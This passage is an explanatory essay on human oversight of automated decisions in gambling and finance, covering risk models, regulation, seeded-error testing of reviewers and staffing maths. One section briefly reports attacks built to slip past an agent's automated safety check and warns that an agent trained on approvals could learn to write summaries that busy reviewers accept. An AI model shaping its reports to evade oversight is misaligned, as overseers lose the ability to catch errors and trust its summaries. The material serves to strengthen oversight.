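If about 25% of flags are correct (p), the harm an intervention prevents for a correctly flagged customer (H) has to be at least three times the harm it does to a wrongly flagged one (C). Sending a message easily meets this condition. So does blocking an account for one night, because a wrongly flagged customer loses an evening's entertainment, while a correctly flagged one may be kept from gambling away the rent. Permanently closing an account based on a flag is much harder to justify.

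Human review makes the remaining restrictions more accurate, but it also releases some customers at risk. If reviewers correctly keep the restriction on 80% of the customers at risk and correctly lift it for 80% of the others, 1,280 people at risk and 980 others remain restricted. The share of correct restrictions rises from 25% to 57%. But the reviewers have released 320 people whom the model had caught, so the process now misses 720 of the 2,000 customers at risk instead of 400. Unlike a second manager who can stop a payment, a reviewer who can lift a block adds misses. This is a reason to replace doubtful blocks with a limit and closer monitoring before removing them.

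The operator should also review a random sample of the 93,500 unflagged customers. A sample of 1,000 would contain about four people at serious risk. That is too few to measure the miss rate precisely, but reviewers may learn from those cases what the model misses.

Real models may perform worse than the 80% and 5% in this example suggest. A 2023 study by Murch and colleagues compared six machine-learning methods on the accounts of 9,145 customers of Quebec's state-owned gambling site. The best model for identifying high-risk customers had an area under the curve of about 83%, which means it would score a randomly chosen high-risk customer above a randomly chosen other customer about 83% of the time.

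An operator can always detect more people by accepting more false alarms, so that figure does not directly give a detection rate. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, such a model would detect only about 37% of high-risk customers at a 5% false-alarm rate. The operator in the example would then get about 5,650 flags, and 13% of them would be correct. Detecting 80% at the same false-alarm rate would require an area of about 96%.

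The meaning of a model's score also depends on what the model was trained to predict. The Quebec customers had filled in the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a questionnaire about gambling problems over the past year. Their answers show only the problems they admit to, and people who agree to fill in a questionnaire may differ from those who refuse. Other models predict self-exclusion, in which a customer asks an operator to bar him. This label is easy to collect but identifies only customers who ask for help. A model trained on it may give a low score to a customer who is losing his savings and has no intention of stopping.

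An operator that buys a model should ask what the vendor counted as a correct answer and how often the model was right. It should also test the model on its own customers, because slot players in one country and sports bettors in another may show different signs of gambling problems.

### Speaking to the customer

Dutch law requires a gambling operator that reasonably suspects excessive gambling or addiction to investigate through a personal conversation with the customer. According to the Kansspelautoriteit's *Guidance ‘Persoonlijk onderhoud’* (2026), the operator should normally seek contact within days or weeks, not months. The regulator prefers a phone call, encourages video and accepts live chat in some situations. It considers email alone undesirable, because an employee cannot easily ask follow-up questions.

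The employee must be trained in addiction prevention. She asks about the customer's gambling and its effects on his money, family, work and health, and compares his answers with his playing data. If Daniel says he works nights and plays after his shift, his playing at 1 a.m. may no longer be a warning sign. The guidance gives a similar example of a night worker who gambles from 5:30 to 6 a.m. But night work does not explain the refused deposit or the jump from £40 to £900, so the employee should ask about those too. If she doubts his answers, the operator must still intervene.

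Many customers never have this conversation. *Onderzoek naar de invulling van het persoonlijk onderhoud* (2026), the Kansspelautoriteit's study of how operators conduct these conversations, drew on interviews with six operators and three treatment organisations, and on a survey of 21 current or former gamblers who had been in treatment. Five of the six operators reported low response rates, and the three that could give a figure put it between 15% and 30%. The sixth got responses from 70% to 80% of customers, but only about half of its cases led to a conversation. One operator held 99% of its conversations by email.

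The regulator recommends blocking customers as soon as the operator invites them to talk. Operators told the regulator that blocked customers were more likely to call back. But a block also gives a customer a reason to say whatever will get his account back. One survey respondent saw the conversation mainly as a formality for regaining access, and two of the three treatment organisations thought it usually had little effect on people already addicted. The block is still worthwhile because it stops losses, but the employee should not lift it just because the customer sounded convincing. She can ask him to estimate how much he has lost before she tells him the real figure. A large underestimate is useful evidence of a problem, even if he denies having one.

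The treatment organisations thought a conversation could be more effective earlier, while a customer is taking risks but is not yet addicted. The regulator therefore distinguishes the required conversation from an ordinary one, which does not have to cover every topic in the law. An employee could have called Daniel when his deposits first began to rise.

If the customer doesn't respond, the case should become more urgent. Under the policy rule, several attempts through different channels can satisfy the duty to hold a conversation, but the regulator regards continued silence as a reason, in principle, to suspect that he may harm himself or people close to him. The operator should then advise him to join Cruks, the national register of people excluded from gambling. The last step is to notify the regulator of his problem gambling, which may lead to his being registered against his will. The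 Kansspelautoriteit's *Onderzoek naar de kennisgeving problematisch speelgedrag (Cruks)* describes this notification as the heaviest intervention.

Dutch enforcement cases show that collecting the data is not enough. In May 2026 the Kansspelautoriteit (2026) imposed a fine of €886,000 on the operator 711, which had fallen short in analysing the behaviour of ten customers, intervening and holding personal conversations with them between February 2022 and June 2024. In October 2025 the Kansspelautoriteit (2025) fined Optdeck €4 million for breaches that included failing in the same duty to investigate through a conversation. That month the Kansspelautoriteit (2025) also fined LeoVegas €500,000 for poor analysis and intervention in the cases of ten customers.

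Guidance from Britain's Gambling Commission describes similar failures, in which operators correctly identified harm but acted so slowly that it got worse. In one case, a customer mentioned a recent bereavement and said they were struggling with gambling, but the operator kept offering bonuses. The operator could have noticed the problem without a model by linking its customer service desk to the system that sent the bonuses.

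In November 2025 the Kansspelautoriteit (2025) ordered Hillside to record and analyse signs that customers could no longer afford their gambling, and to follow up with checks based on documents. The information in those documents must be sufficient, correct and verifiable, so Hillside could not rely only on a customer's assurance that he earns enough.

### Contesting an automated decision

Daniel may think the block is unfair. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the organisation relies on the contract or the person's agreement, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest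 the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

A closed account or a long block might count as a significant effect on a customer, but a pop-up about spending hardly would. The British guidance lists disrupting a customer's choice as an example of a significant effect. When a decision has such an effect, the guidance requires the operator to tell the customer about the decision and their right to contest it.

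Operators cannot necessarily avoid Article 22 by having a person act on the model's output. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither SCHUFA nor a lender that simply followed its score would have had to answer for the decision.

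The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that supplies risk scores to gambling operators. If employees restrict almost everyone with a score above 80, the score probably determines the outcome, even if an employee confirms each restriction. If reviewers regularly overrule the model, that is better evidence of human judgement than a policy requiring it.

The UK relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions in more situations, provided they inform the people affected and let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involved no "meaningful human involvement". Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health information. These could apply to gambling operators, because a score that predicts addiction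 may reveal information about a customer's health.

Unlike the Dutch duty to hold a conversation and the brief review under Code 3.4.3, these rights take effect only if the customer uses them. Operators need both kinds of safeguard because the people who complain about a block are not necessarily those whom the model misclassified, and someone desperate to keep gambling has a strong reason to object even if the block was correct.

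Daniel's objection should go to an employee who did not make the first decision and who has the authority to reverse it. She needs the facts behind the score, any documents he sends and a deadline, perhaps three working days. The block should stay in place during the review. If the block is wrong, he loses a few days of gambling, but if every objection lifted a block, objecting would become the easiest way to avoid one.

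### Withdrawals held for money-laundering checks

The operator lets Daniel return with a deposit limit of £100 a month. Some weeks later he wins £14,000 and asks to withdraw it. A different model, which screens for money laundering, detects that he has used three payment cards, one of them in another name. The software holds the withdrawal until an employee reviews it.

This resembles a bank holding a suspicious payment, except that Daniel may gamble the money away while he waits if it stays in his playing balance. The operator would then profit from its own delay. The software should therefore move the £14,000 to a separate balance that he cannot bet with. The operator should also set a deadline for the review and measure how long holds last, because a check that takes ten days for winners is hard to defend if it takes ten minutes for depositors.

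The reviewer may find that the third card belongs to Daniel's wife and that she agreed to the deposits. If the reviewer instead suspects money laundering, she reports it to the employee who handles such reports, who decides whether to inform the National Crime Agency. That employee may also have to ask the agency for consent before the firm pays out, and wait up to seven working days for an answer. British law restricts what staff may tell a customer about such a report, so Daniel may not learn the real reason for the delay. A colleague who did not order the hold and can see the full file should then check that the hold is still justified.

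Reviewers can assess a case properly only if they know why the software flagged it. The Gambling Commission's October 2025 bulletin, *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing casework trends*, warns that some operators do not fully understand how their algorithms work as a money-laundering control. In some firms, the team handling an alert could not address the risk because it could not see what had caused the alert. A reviewer in that position can only guess, or approve the withdrawal because nothing looks wrong.

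The Commission's assessors also found that some models failed to identify or escalate high-risk indicators because of how the operator had configured them. Others needed a certain amount of activity before they could score a customer, so new customers could move large sums without a score. A fixed limit on how much new customers can move would reduce this risk until the model has enough data to score them.

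Some models predicted which customers would become the subject of a suspicious activity report, a firm's report to the authorities about possible money laundering. They learned from customers whom staff had already reported, and missed risks that had not appeared in those cases. As with self-exclusion, a model that learns from earlier reports can repeat the oversights of the people who wrote them, so agreement between the model and those people is weak evidence that either is right.

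Assessors now typically ask what an algorithm scores, how it weights each factor and why, where the thresholds lie, what triggers an escalation and how the operator checks that the system is effective. For a predictive model, they also ask what it is meant to predict. They then test how the algorithm treated individual customers. An operator can prepare by picking 20 recent customers, including several whom the model did not flag, and explaining each result from its own records. The operator must make those records at the time of each decision, because the Commission does not accept records added later.

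The bulletin covers tools against money laundering, not models that detect harmful gambling. But a harm model with no data on new customers would have the same gap, and Code 3.4.3 requires monitoring from the day an account opens. The Commission also found that operators had used AI or consultants to draft risk assessments and policies that contained incorrect information, and that some did not know what their own policies contained. It still considers properly trained staff necessary to identify and manage suspicious activity.

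Neither the Gambling Commission nor the Kansspelautoriteit has yet set detailed rules on how operators should build or test AI models for detecting harm. *The Commission's approach to Artificial Intelligence* says that the Gambling Commission wants to understand how the industry uses AI and to regulate it where appropriate, but its principle of "appropriate human intervention" applies to the Commission's own use of AI. The Kansspelautoriteit's *Toezichtagenda 2025* announced a study of operators' AI models, but the regulator's 2026 guidance covers only the conversation with the customer and not the model that leads to it.

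### Reviewers and profitable customers

An operator earns the most from the customers it may have the strongest reason to restrict. Closing the account of someone who loses £4,000 a month costs the operator £48,000 a year in revenue. If an account manager receives 2% of what her customers lose, she gives up £960 a year. She may sincerely believe that the customer can afford his losses, because she has met him and he has always been cheerful, but someone else should decide whether to close his account.

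The Kansspelautoriteit's study concludes that this conflict hinders the required conversations. According to the treatment organisations, some customers also find it contradictory that the company they lost money to now asks whether they are all right. All five survey respondents who had had such a conversation disagreed that it had led them to the right help, and two said that nobody had mentioned help at all. These five people came from one treatment provider and cannot represent all customers, and people whom the conversation did help may never have needed treatment.

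Fines may not outweigh the revenue. Suppose an operator neglects 1,000 customers like this and the regulator builds a case on ten of them. A fine of €886,000 would cost €886 per neglected customer, less than the operator earns from one of them in a week. The regulator can also order changes or threaten the licence, but it has to find the cases first.

Separate reporting lines address the conflict inside the firm. Reviewers should report to a compliance director, who reports to the board and not to the head of sales, and their pay should not depend on revenue. Casinos separate surveillance from the gaming floor for the same reason. Commercial staff can pass on what they know about a customer, but they should not be able to lift a block. For the most profitable 1% of customers, the operator could require two people from outside the commercial department to approve lifting a block.

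Dutch rules contain a test of independence that operators could borrow. Under the policy rule, the analyst who rates how addictive a company's games are must be separate from its management, unless the analyst comes from outside the company. The analyst may not promote the games or recruit and retain players, must be able to gather information without interference, and may not take instructions from people with other interests. The rule does not apply this test to employees who review individual accounts, although they probably face more pressure, since each decision affects the revenue from a particular customer.

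Separating reviewers from customers has drawbacks. Reviewers may misread a harmless change, such as a regular customer's usual heavy betting during one racing festival. They may also become too cautious, because they are blamed when a customer comes to harm but get no credit when one happily continues. The operator can compare how often reviewers lift blocks for its most profitable customers and for others with similar risk scores. If they lift 60% of blocks in the first group and 35% in the second, someone outside both departments should read the files.

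A more radical remedy is to have an independent organisation hold the conversations. All three treatment organisations in the Dutch study liked the idea, and 13 of the 21 survey respondents would have welcomed it. An outside body would have no revenue to protect and might know more about addiction. It could also see when a customer moves to another operator after being contacted, which treatment organisations say happens. But the operator would still control the data and the block, and it might take its own duty less seriously if someone else held the conversations. The regulator did not study how outsourcing would affect compliance.

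The rules may change before anyone tests this. The Dutch government said in a letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026) that it wants to strengthen online operators' duty of care and ban advertising for online gambling. It is also examining whether fewer licences would protect customers better. Fewer operators would be easier to inspect, but each would still have an interest in keeping its most profitable customers.

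## Testing whether human reviewers still catch errors

Reviewers whose pay doesn't depend on revenue have less reason to let a fault through, but they may still fail to notice it. A firm can find out only by testing them, and it has to keep testing because a reviewer who reads every document in the first month may, a year later, approve payments without reading the documents.

### Why reviewing gets worse

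Suppose an employee approves payments prepared by an AI agent. If one payment in 2,000 is faulty and she reviews 100 a day, she sees a faulty one about once a month. If she approved every payment without reading it, she would still make the right decision 99.95% of the time, and nobody would notice until a loss was discovered.

Every correct payment the agent makes gives the reviewer another reason to trust the next one, which is how automation bias develops. The reviewer also gets used to the approval screen. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers who work with AI agents, cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to a warning they see repeatedly.

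The reviewer may also have too little time. If 400 payments arrive in a seven-hour shift, she has 63 seconds for each. If it takes three minutes to compare the invoice, the order and the supplier's record, she can properly check only 140 of them.

Approving a payment is also usually the safer choice for a reviewer who wants to avoid blame. If she refuses a good payment, the supplier complains that afternoon and her manager asks why. If she approves a bad one, the loss may not surface for months, and she can say that the AI agent recommended it. Managers can change this by treating a reasonable refusal as good work even if the payment turns out to be genuine.

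Stephen T warns that attackers may generate many harmless-looking requests until tired reviewers approve them by reflex. Limiting the number of requests from one source would make this harder.

### Experiments on people overseeing AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked each participant to choose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants earned more if they chose someone who had done many sums or repaid a lot.

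One group of 460 decided without AI. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The remaining 477 saw recommendations from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Those who decided without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model. The discriminatory model reversed it and also led participants to choose against Italians.

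Yet participants didn't defer much to either model. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the participants' behaviour as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination.

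Participants overrode the models often, but not selectively enough to remove the discrimination. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that oversight is good. The experiment can't show what share of errors participants caught, because no single choice between two applicants was known to be an error.

A test with a known error produced much worse results. Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, writes and runs software, and can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic paid 1,053 people to use the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

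The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fading attention could explain the drop, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The testers added very little to the automated check. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a treasurer who answers for her company's money would presumably do better. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the check wrongly blocked. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

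In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cites an earlier figure of 93%. In the study's own survey, 47.7% of respondents believed they read such requests carefully. An approval rate alone can't show whether they do, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% deserved refusal.

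Reviewers can't judge some requests, however carefully they read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these cases the agent's actions had been approved automatically, and in 31 the request didn't make its effects clear. For example, someone asked to approve a short command that runs a script can't see what the script will do. Similarly, a finance manager asked to "release batch 0417" can't see from the request which payments the batch contains.

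Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, moving from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop." This can work for software that they can restore to an earlier version, but not for wire transfers, which they can't reverse once they have settled.

### Seeding errors

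A firm can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting items it knows are faulty among the ones they review. Someone outside the review team should prepare these items from past losses, near misses and known frauds, and give each one the kind of confident summary the AI agent would normally write.

The test errors should vary in difficulty. Suppose a reviewer catches all 40 payments with an extra zero but only five of ten with a plausible but wrong account number. Her overall catch rate is 90%, yet she misses half of the errors that a criminal is most likely to cause. The firm should report a separate catch rate for each kind of error.

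The test should also include some unusual but genuine payments, because a reviewer who rejects everything odd will catch every seeded error but also hold up a lot of legitimate business.

A seeded payment must never leave the firm. The payment software can give it a hidden mark that blocks its release, and staff should test that block before the programme starts. A coordinator must also be able to tell the reviewer that the payment was a test as soon as she tries to call the supplier or warn the bank.

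The software should insert the errors at random times, including late in a shift. Staff should know the firm runs such tests, but not when. A catch should count only if the reviewer gives the right reason. If she rejects a payment because the order number is missing but overlooks the false account number, she has missed the inserted error.

Testing with seeded errors probably also makes reviewers more alert, because they see faults more often. If one payment in 100 is a seeded error and only one in 2,000 was faulty before, faults become about 20 times as common, and a reviewer sees one almost every day. The extra alertness is useful if seeding continues all year. If seeding lasts for two weeks, the result may overstate how well reviewers catch errors in the other fifty weeks.

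### How much a small test can show

At one seeded error a day, a reviewer will have seen 50 after ten weeks. Suppose she catches 45 of them, or 90%. A common formula for the 95% confidence interval, called the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured catch rate, n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96. With p at 0.9 and n at 50, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. If the firm requires a catch rate of at least 85%, this test can't settle whether she meets it. Larger tests narrow the range:

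| Errors caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% |

Small tests are also poor at detecting a decline. Suppose the firm investigates whenever a reviewer misses ten or more errors out of 50. A reviewer whose true catch rate is 90% will trigger an investigation only about 2% of the time, but if that rate falls to 80%, the chance rises to only 56%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a fall between two periods, the firm would need to test the reviewer on about 200 errors in each period.

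A firm can get a usable estimate of how often reviewers miss errors faster by combining the results of ten reviewers. The combined figure is good enough to judge the process, for example to check whether a new screen has made people less careful. It can't identify the weakest reviewer, so the firm shouldn't discipline anyone over a few misses.

### Approval rates, review times and second reviews

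While the seeded results accumulate, other records can suggest where reviewers may be missing errors. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls on organisations to regularly audit whether human oversight is effective. It suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, how long they take to respond, and whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

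In its draft, the Financial Stability Board wanted firms to investigate both unvarying approval, which it calls rubber-stamping, and overrides that suggest the agent is persistently wrong. A reviewer who rejects 30% of an agent's payments may be doing her job well, in which case the firm should fix the agent.

Comparing reviewers' rejection rates is fair only if the software assigns payments at random. If colleagues reject 1% of similar payments, an equally strict reviewer has less than a 1% chance of rejecting none of 500, so someone should check the work of a reviewer who rejects none. But if that reviewer handles only payments to long-standing suppliers, the lower rate may be correct.

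Review times are most useful when they are very short. If opening the documents takes 20 seconds, a reviewer who approves in five seconds hasn't read them. A normal review time is weak evidence that the reviewer is catching errors. In one study, students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had checked them spent as long looking as students who inspected boards without a robot, but missed more defects.

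Seeded errors reveal only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. To find others, the firm should send a random sample of approved items to another reviewer, mixed in with her ordinary work so that she doesn't know a colleague has already approved them. The software can hold each sampled payment until she has finished, or she can review a copy after the payment has gone out.

Suppose a second reviewer checks 1,000 of 10,000 approved payments and finds two faults. If she catches 80% of faults, the best estimate is that 25 of the 10,000 were faulty. With only two found, the true number could be from about 3 to 90. It may be higher if both reviewers tend to overlook the same faults.

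When a reviewer's test results fall, the firm should first check her workload and her screen, because retraining won't help if she has only 63 seconds per payment. It can shorten her queue, show her the errors she missed and test her again. Until her results recover, another person should review her largest approvals. If all reviewers miss the same kind of error, the firm should change the process.

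### Changes that may help reviewers

Some experimental evidence supports having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. In Cymek's inspection experiments, people who saw a reliable partner's marks spent less time on each image than first inspectors needed. A payment reviewer could look up the account number and enter it before seeing the agent's version. This takes longer, so it suits large payments. General opinions formed in advance don't seem to be enough. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study stated which characteristics they valued before they saw any recommendations, but the models still influenced them.

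IMDA suggests requiring written reasons for high-risk actions, but the evidence for this is indirect. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may engage more with a decision that needs some thought, or they may reject a plan simply because they dislike it. Reviewers who must fill in a comment box can soon start writing "checked, OK" every time, so it is better to ask for a fact they can get only by doing the check, such as who at the supplier confirmed the new account.

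The testers' catch rate fell during a session, which is a reason to rotate people between tasks within a day. But Anthropic reports no results for testers who took a break, so it is unclear how much a break restores the rate. Moving reviewers between teams every few months may help them notice habits that others take for granted, but newcomers lack some local knowledge and may not know, for example, that one supplier always invoices twice in December.

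A cap of 20 items an hour gives a reviewer three minutes for each, but the reviewer may still decide faster. Unless the queue also shrinks, payments will pile up and staff will approve them in bulk at the deadline. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that some users switched off approval requests because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. Firms can shorten the queue by having software reject payments that break a fixed rule and by moving small ones to later review.

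A second AI can rank the remaining items so that people spend their time on the most suspicious ones. Suppose 1,000 payments contain ten faults and the AI places eight of them in the top 100. A reviewer who checks those 100 carefully and catches 90% of the faults among them will find about seven. If she skimmed all 1,000 and caught half the faults, she would find five. She should also check a random sample of the low-ranked payments.

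Anthropic's results support this approach, since the automated check's catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. But the ranking AI needs testing with seeded errors too. Anthropic's check at first missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it, and 7% after improvements.

Firms should be careful about training the agent on reviewers' decisions. The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends using overrides to improve the AI, which makes sense when the overrides are right. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the risk that reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards, leads it to evade oversight. An agent rewarded for each approval could learn to write summaries that busy reviewers accept. Rewarding it for verified results would reduce this risk.

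### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system. The design must help them remain aware of automation bias. The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that awareness isn't enough, because participants who had been warned about a discriminatory model followed it anyway.

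Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. These organisations must also monitor the system, follow the provider's instructions and keep its logs for at least six months. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial services law.

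These duties apply to only some financial and gambling systems:

| Use of AI | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Picking out barred gamblers by face recognition | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | No |
| Preparing or approving ordinary payments | No |
| Trading shares | No |
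| Detecting harmful gambling from account activity | Not normally |

An agent can move into the high-risk category when its job changes. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments becomes high-risk if it also assesses creditworthiness. The credit rule covers only people, so a model that scores only corporate borrowers falls outside it.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and, for a different group of systems, to 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date applies to the high-risk uses in the table. More detailed European standards on human oversight were still in draft in April 2026.

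Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires seeded errors. A bank could comply on paper by appointing a trained reviewer with the authority to stop the system, without ever finding out whether she notices errors. Test results would be much stronger evidence that its oversight works.

Fairness is harder to test than accuracy. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 also aims to protect fundamental rights, and that people may disagree about what the fair outcome would have been. This makes it difficult to prove that the AI wrongly influenced a reviewer, and the paper describes expert testimony as the only viable method for now. A bank can still test for consistency. It could create pairs of fictitious loan applications that differ only in the applicant's gender, put the two in the queue several weeks apart, and compare the decisions over many pairs.

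### What risk staff and internal audit should test

The business unit shouldn't run these tests by itself, because its managers look better when the results are good. The independent risk function can prepare the seeded errors, set the minimum catch rates and decide when to cut a reviewer's workload. Its staff should compare results by shift, kind of error and position in the queue.

Internal auditors should then test the risk function's work. They can check whether the seeded errors resemble recent frauds, whether anyone removed bad results and whether managers acted on them. They should also plant some errors of their own without telling the risk function. If reviewers catch 38 of 40 errors in the regular programme but only 28 of the auditors' 40, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone may be warning the reviewers, or the regular errors may have become too easy to recognise.

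Auditors can repeat the review of 50 approved payments from the original documents and record how long it takes. If they need four minutes per payment and the reviewers had only one, the firm has a staffing problem. Auditors should also look for payments that a reviewer stopped and a manager later released, and ask who had the authority to release them.

The approval system needs a separate test. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when supervisors are unreachable or when an agent attempts something that no approval policy covers. An auditor can check both cases with a test payment, preferably at a weekend.

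IMDA also recommends training overseers in common agent failures, such as relying on outdated policies, and making sure they have the expertise to judge an agent's actions. Auditors can ask a reviewer to explain several of her recent approvals. If she can only repeat the agent's summary, she probably hasn't checked the documents. IMDA notes that a model's written reasoning isn't always a faithful account of what it did, so the summary may not describe how the agent reached its answer.

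### Whether the reviewer only absorbs the blame

Critics of human oversight say that the reviewer may be there mainly to take the blame. A firm might, for example, give an employee 400 payments a day to review and enough time to check 140. If one she didn't have time to check turns out to be fraudulent, her name is on the approval and she loses her job. Meanwhile, the firm has saved the cost of proper checking, and the AI's supplier can say that a person made the decision.

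The results from Claude Code's testers support this objection. If most people miss a clearly dangerous command, punishing the reviewer whose miss caused a loss will do little to protect the firm. It may also lead reviewers to hide mistakes that the firm needs to learn from.

A reviewer can fairly be held responsible for a decision only if her authority, time and information match that responsibility. The Financial Stability Board writes in its draft that meaningful oversight requires people to have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". A firm can check a reviewer's authority by looking for payments that she stopped and that stayed stopped when a manager objected. It can check her time by comparing the minutes she had with the minutes auditors needed, and her information by finding out whether her screen showed the evidence that would have exposed the fault.

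Formal authority to override the AI may not be enough, because a reviewer who has to guess what her employer wants will probably approve. In follow-up interviews for the Joint Research Centre's study, professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

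Seeded errors can help divide responsibility fairly. If the whole team catches only 50% of false account numbers and managers have known this for six months, the next such loss is mainly the managers' responsibility. If a reviewer had enough time and the right documents but approved without opening them, she should answer for that. The firm needs a different control for faults that no reviewer can see, like the wrong settings that all three people accepted in Citibank's Revlon payment.

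A payment reviewer needs a way to refuse more payments than she can properly check. Once she reaches that limit, the software should send the rest to a colleague or leave them unpaid, and the manager who set the staffing level should deal with the suppliers' complaints.

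## What supervision costs in time and staff

When a bank caps how many payments each reviewer may check, payments above the combined limit have to wait. The bank can then hire more reviewers, accept longer waits or send fewer payments for review. To compare these options, it needs to know how many payments need review and how long each review takes.

Suppose a bank's AI agent works day and night, and 30 of its payments an hour need a person's approval. Each review takes six minutes on average.

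### Covering a post all year

A post is a position that somebody must fill whenever the agent is working, which is 8,760 hours a year if the agent runs around the clock. An employee on a 40-hour week is paid for 2,080 hours a year, but holidays, sickness and training may leave only 1,700. One post therefore takes about 5.2 employees (8,760 ÷ 1,700), so four posts need 21 people and eight need 42.

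If an hour of a reviewer's work costs £40, one post staffed around the clock costs about £350,000 a year, and four cost £1.4 million. Night work usually costs more, and the team also needs a manager.

The bank can save money by matching posts to demand. If only five payments an hour need review between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m., two posts are enough for those hours. Four posts by day and two by night require 16 employees instead of 21. The bank shouldn't go down to one post at night, because a payment that needs two approvals would have to wait until morning.

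### How long a payment waits

Reviewing thirty payments an hour, at six minutes each, would keep three reviewers busy every minute. But payments arrive irregularly, and reviewers can't use a quiet ten minutes to check payments that haven't arrived yet. With only three reviewers the backlog would keep growing, so the bank needs at least four.

The Erlang C formula, which the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges, estimates the wait. Let N be the number of reviewers and S the average review time. The load A is the number of arrivals an hour multiplied by S in hours, which here is 30 × 0.1, or 3. The chance that a payment has to wait is

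P = W ÷ (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)! + W), where W = A^N/N! × N/(N − A)

The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every smaller whole number, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Each term before W is the relative likelihood that a certain number of reviewers are busy, starting with none. W is the relative likelihood that they all are. With four reviewers, the earlier terms add up to 13 and W is 13.5, so P is 13.5 ÷ 26.5, or 51%. The average wait, counting payments that don't wait at all, is

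average wait = P × S ÷ (N − A)

That gives 0.51 × 6 ÷ 1, or about three minutes. Adding a fifth reviewer cuts it to 43 seconds:

| Reviewers on duty | Employees needed | Payments that wait | Average wait | Wait over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | All, eventually | Keeps growing | All, eventually |
| 4 | 21 | 51% | 3 minutes | 10% |
| 5 | 26 | 24% | 43 seconds | 0.8% |
| 6 | 31 | 10% | 12 seconds | Under 0.1% |

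Four reviewers are idle a quarter of the time, so a review that uses £4 of a reviewer's time costs the bank £5.33. A fifth reviewer adds £1.33 per payment. That is poor value if the only benefit is interest, since nine minutes' interest on £250,000 at 5% a year is about 21p. The fifth reviewer may be worthwhile if a delay would make a payment miss a deadline.

Idle time also lets reviewers rest. If each of the four takes a ten-minute break every hour, the bank has the equivalent of 3.3 reviewers for a load of 3, and the wait is much longer than three minutes. So breaks alone can justify the fifth post.

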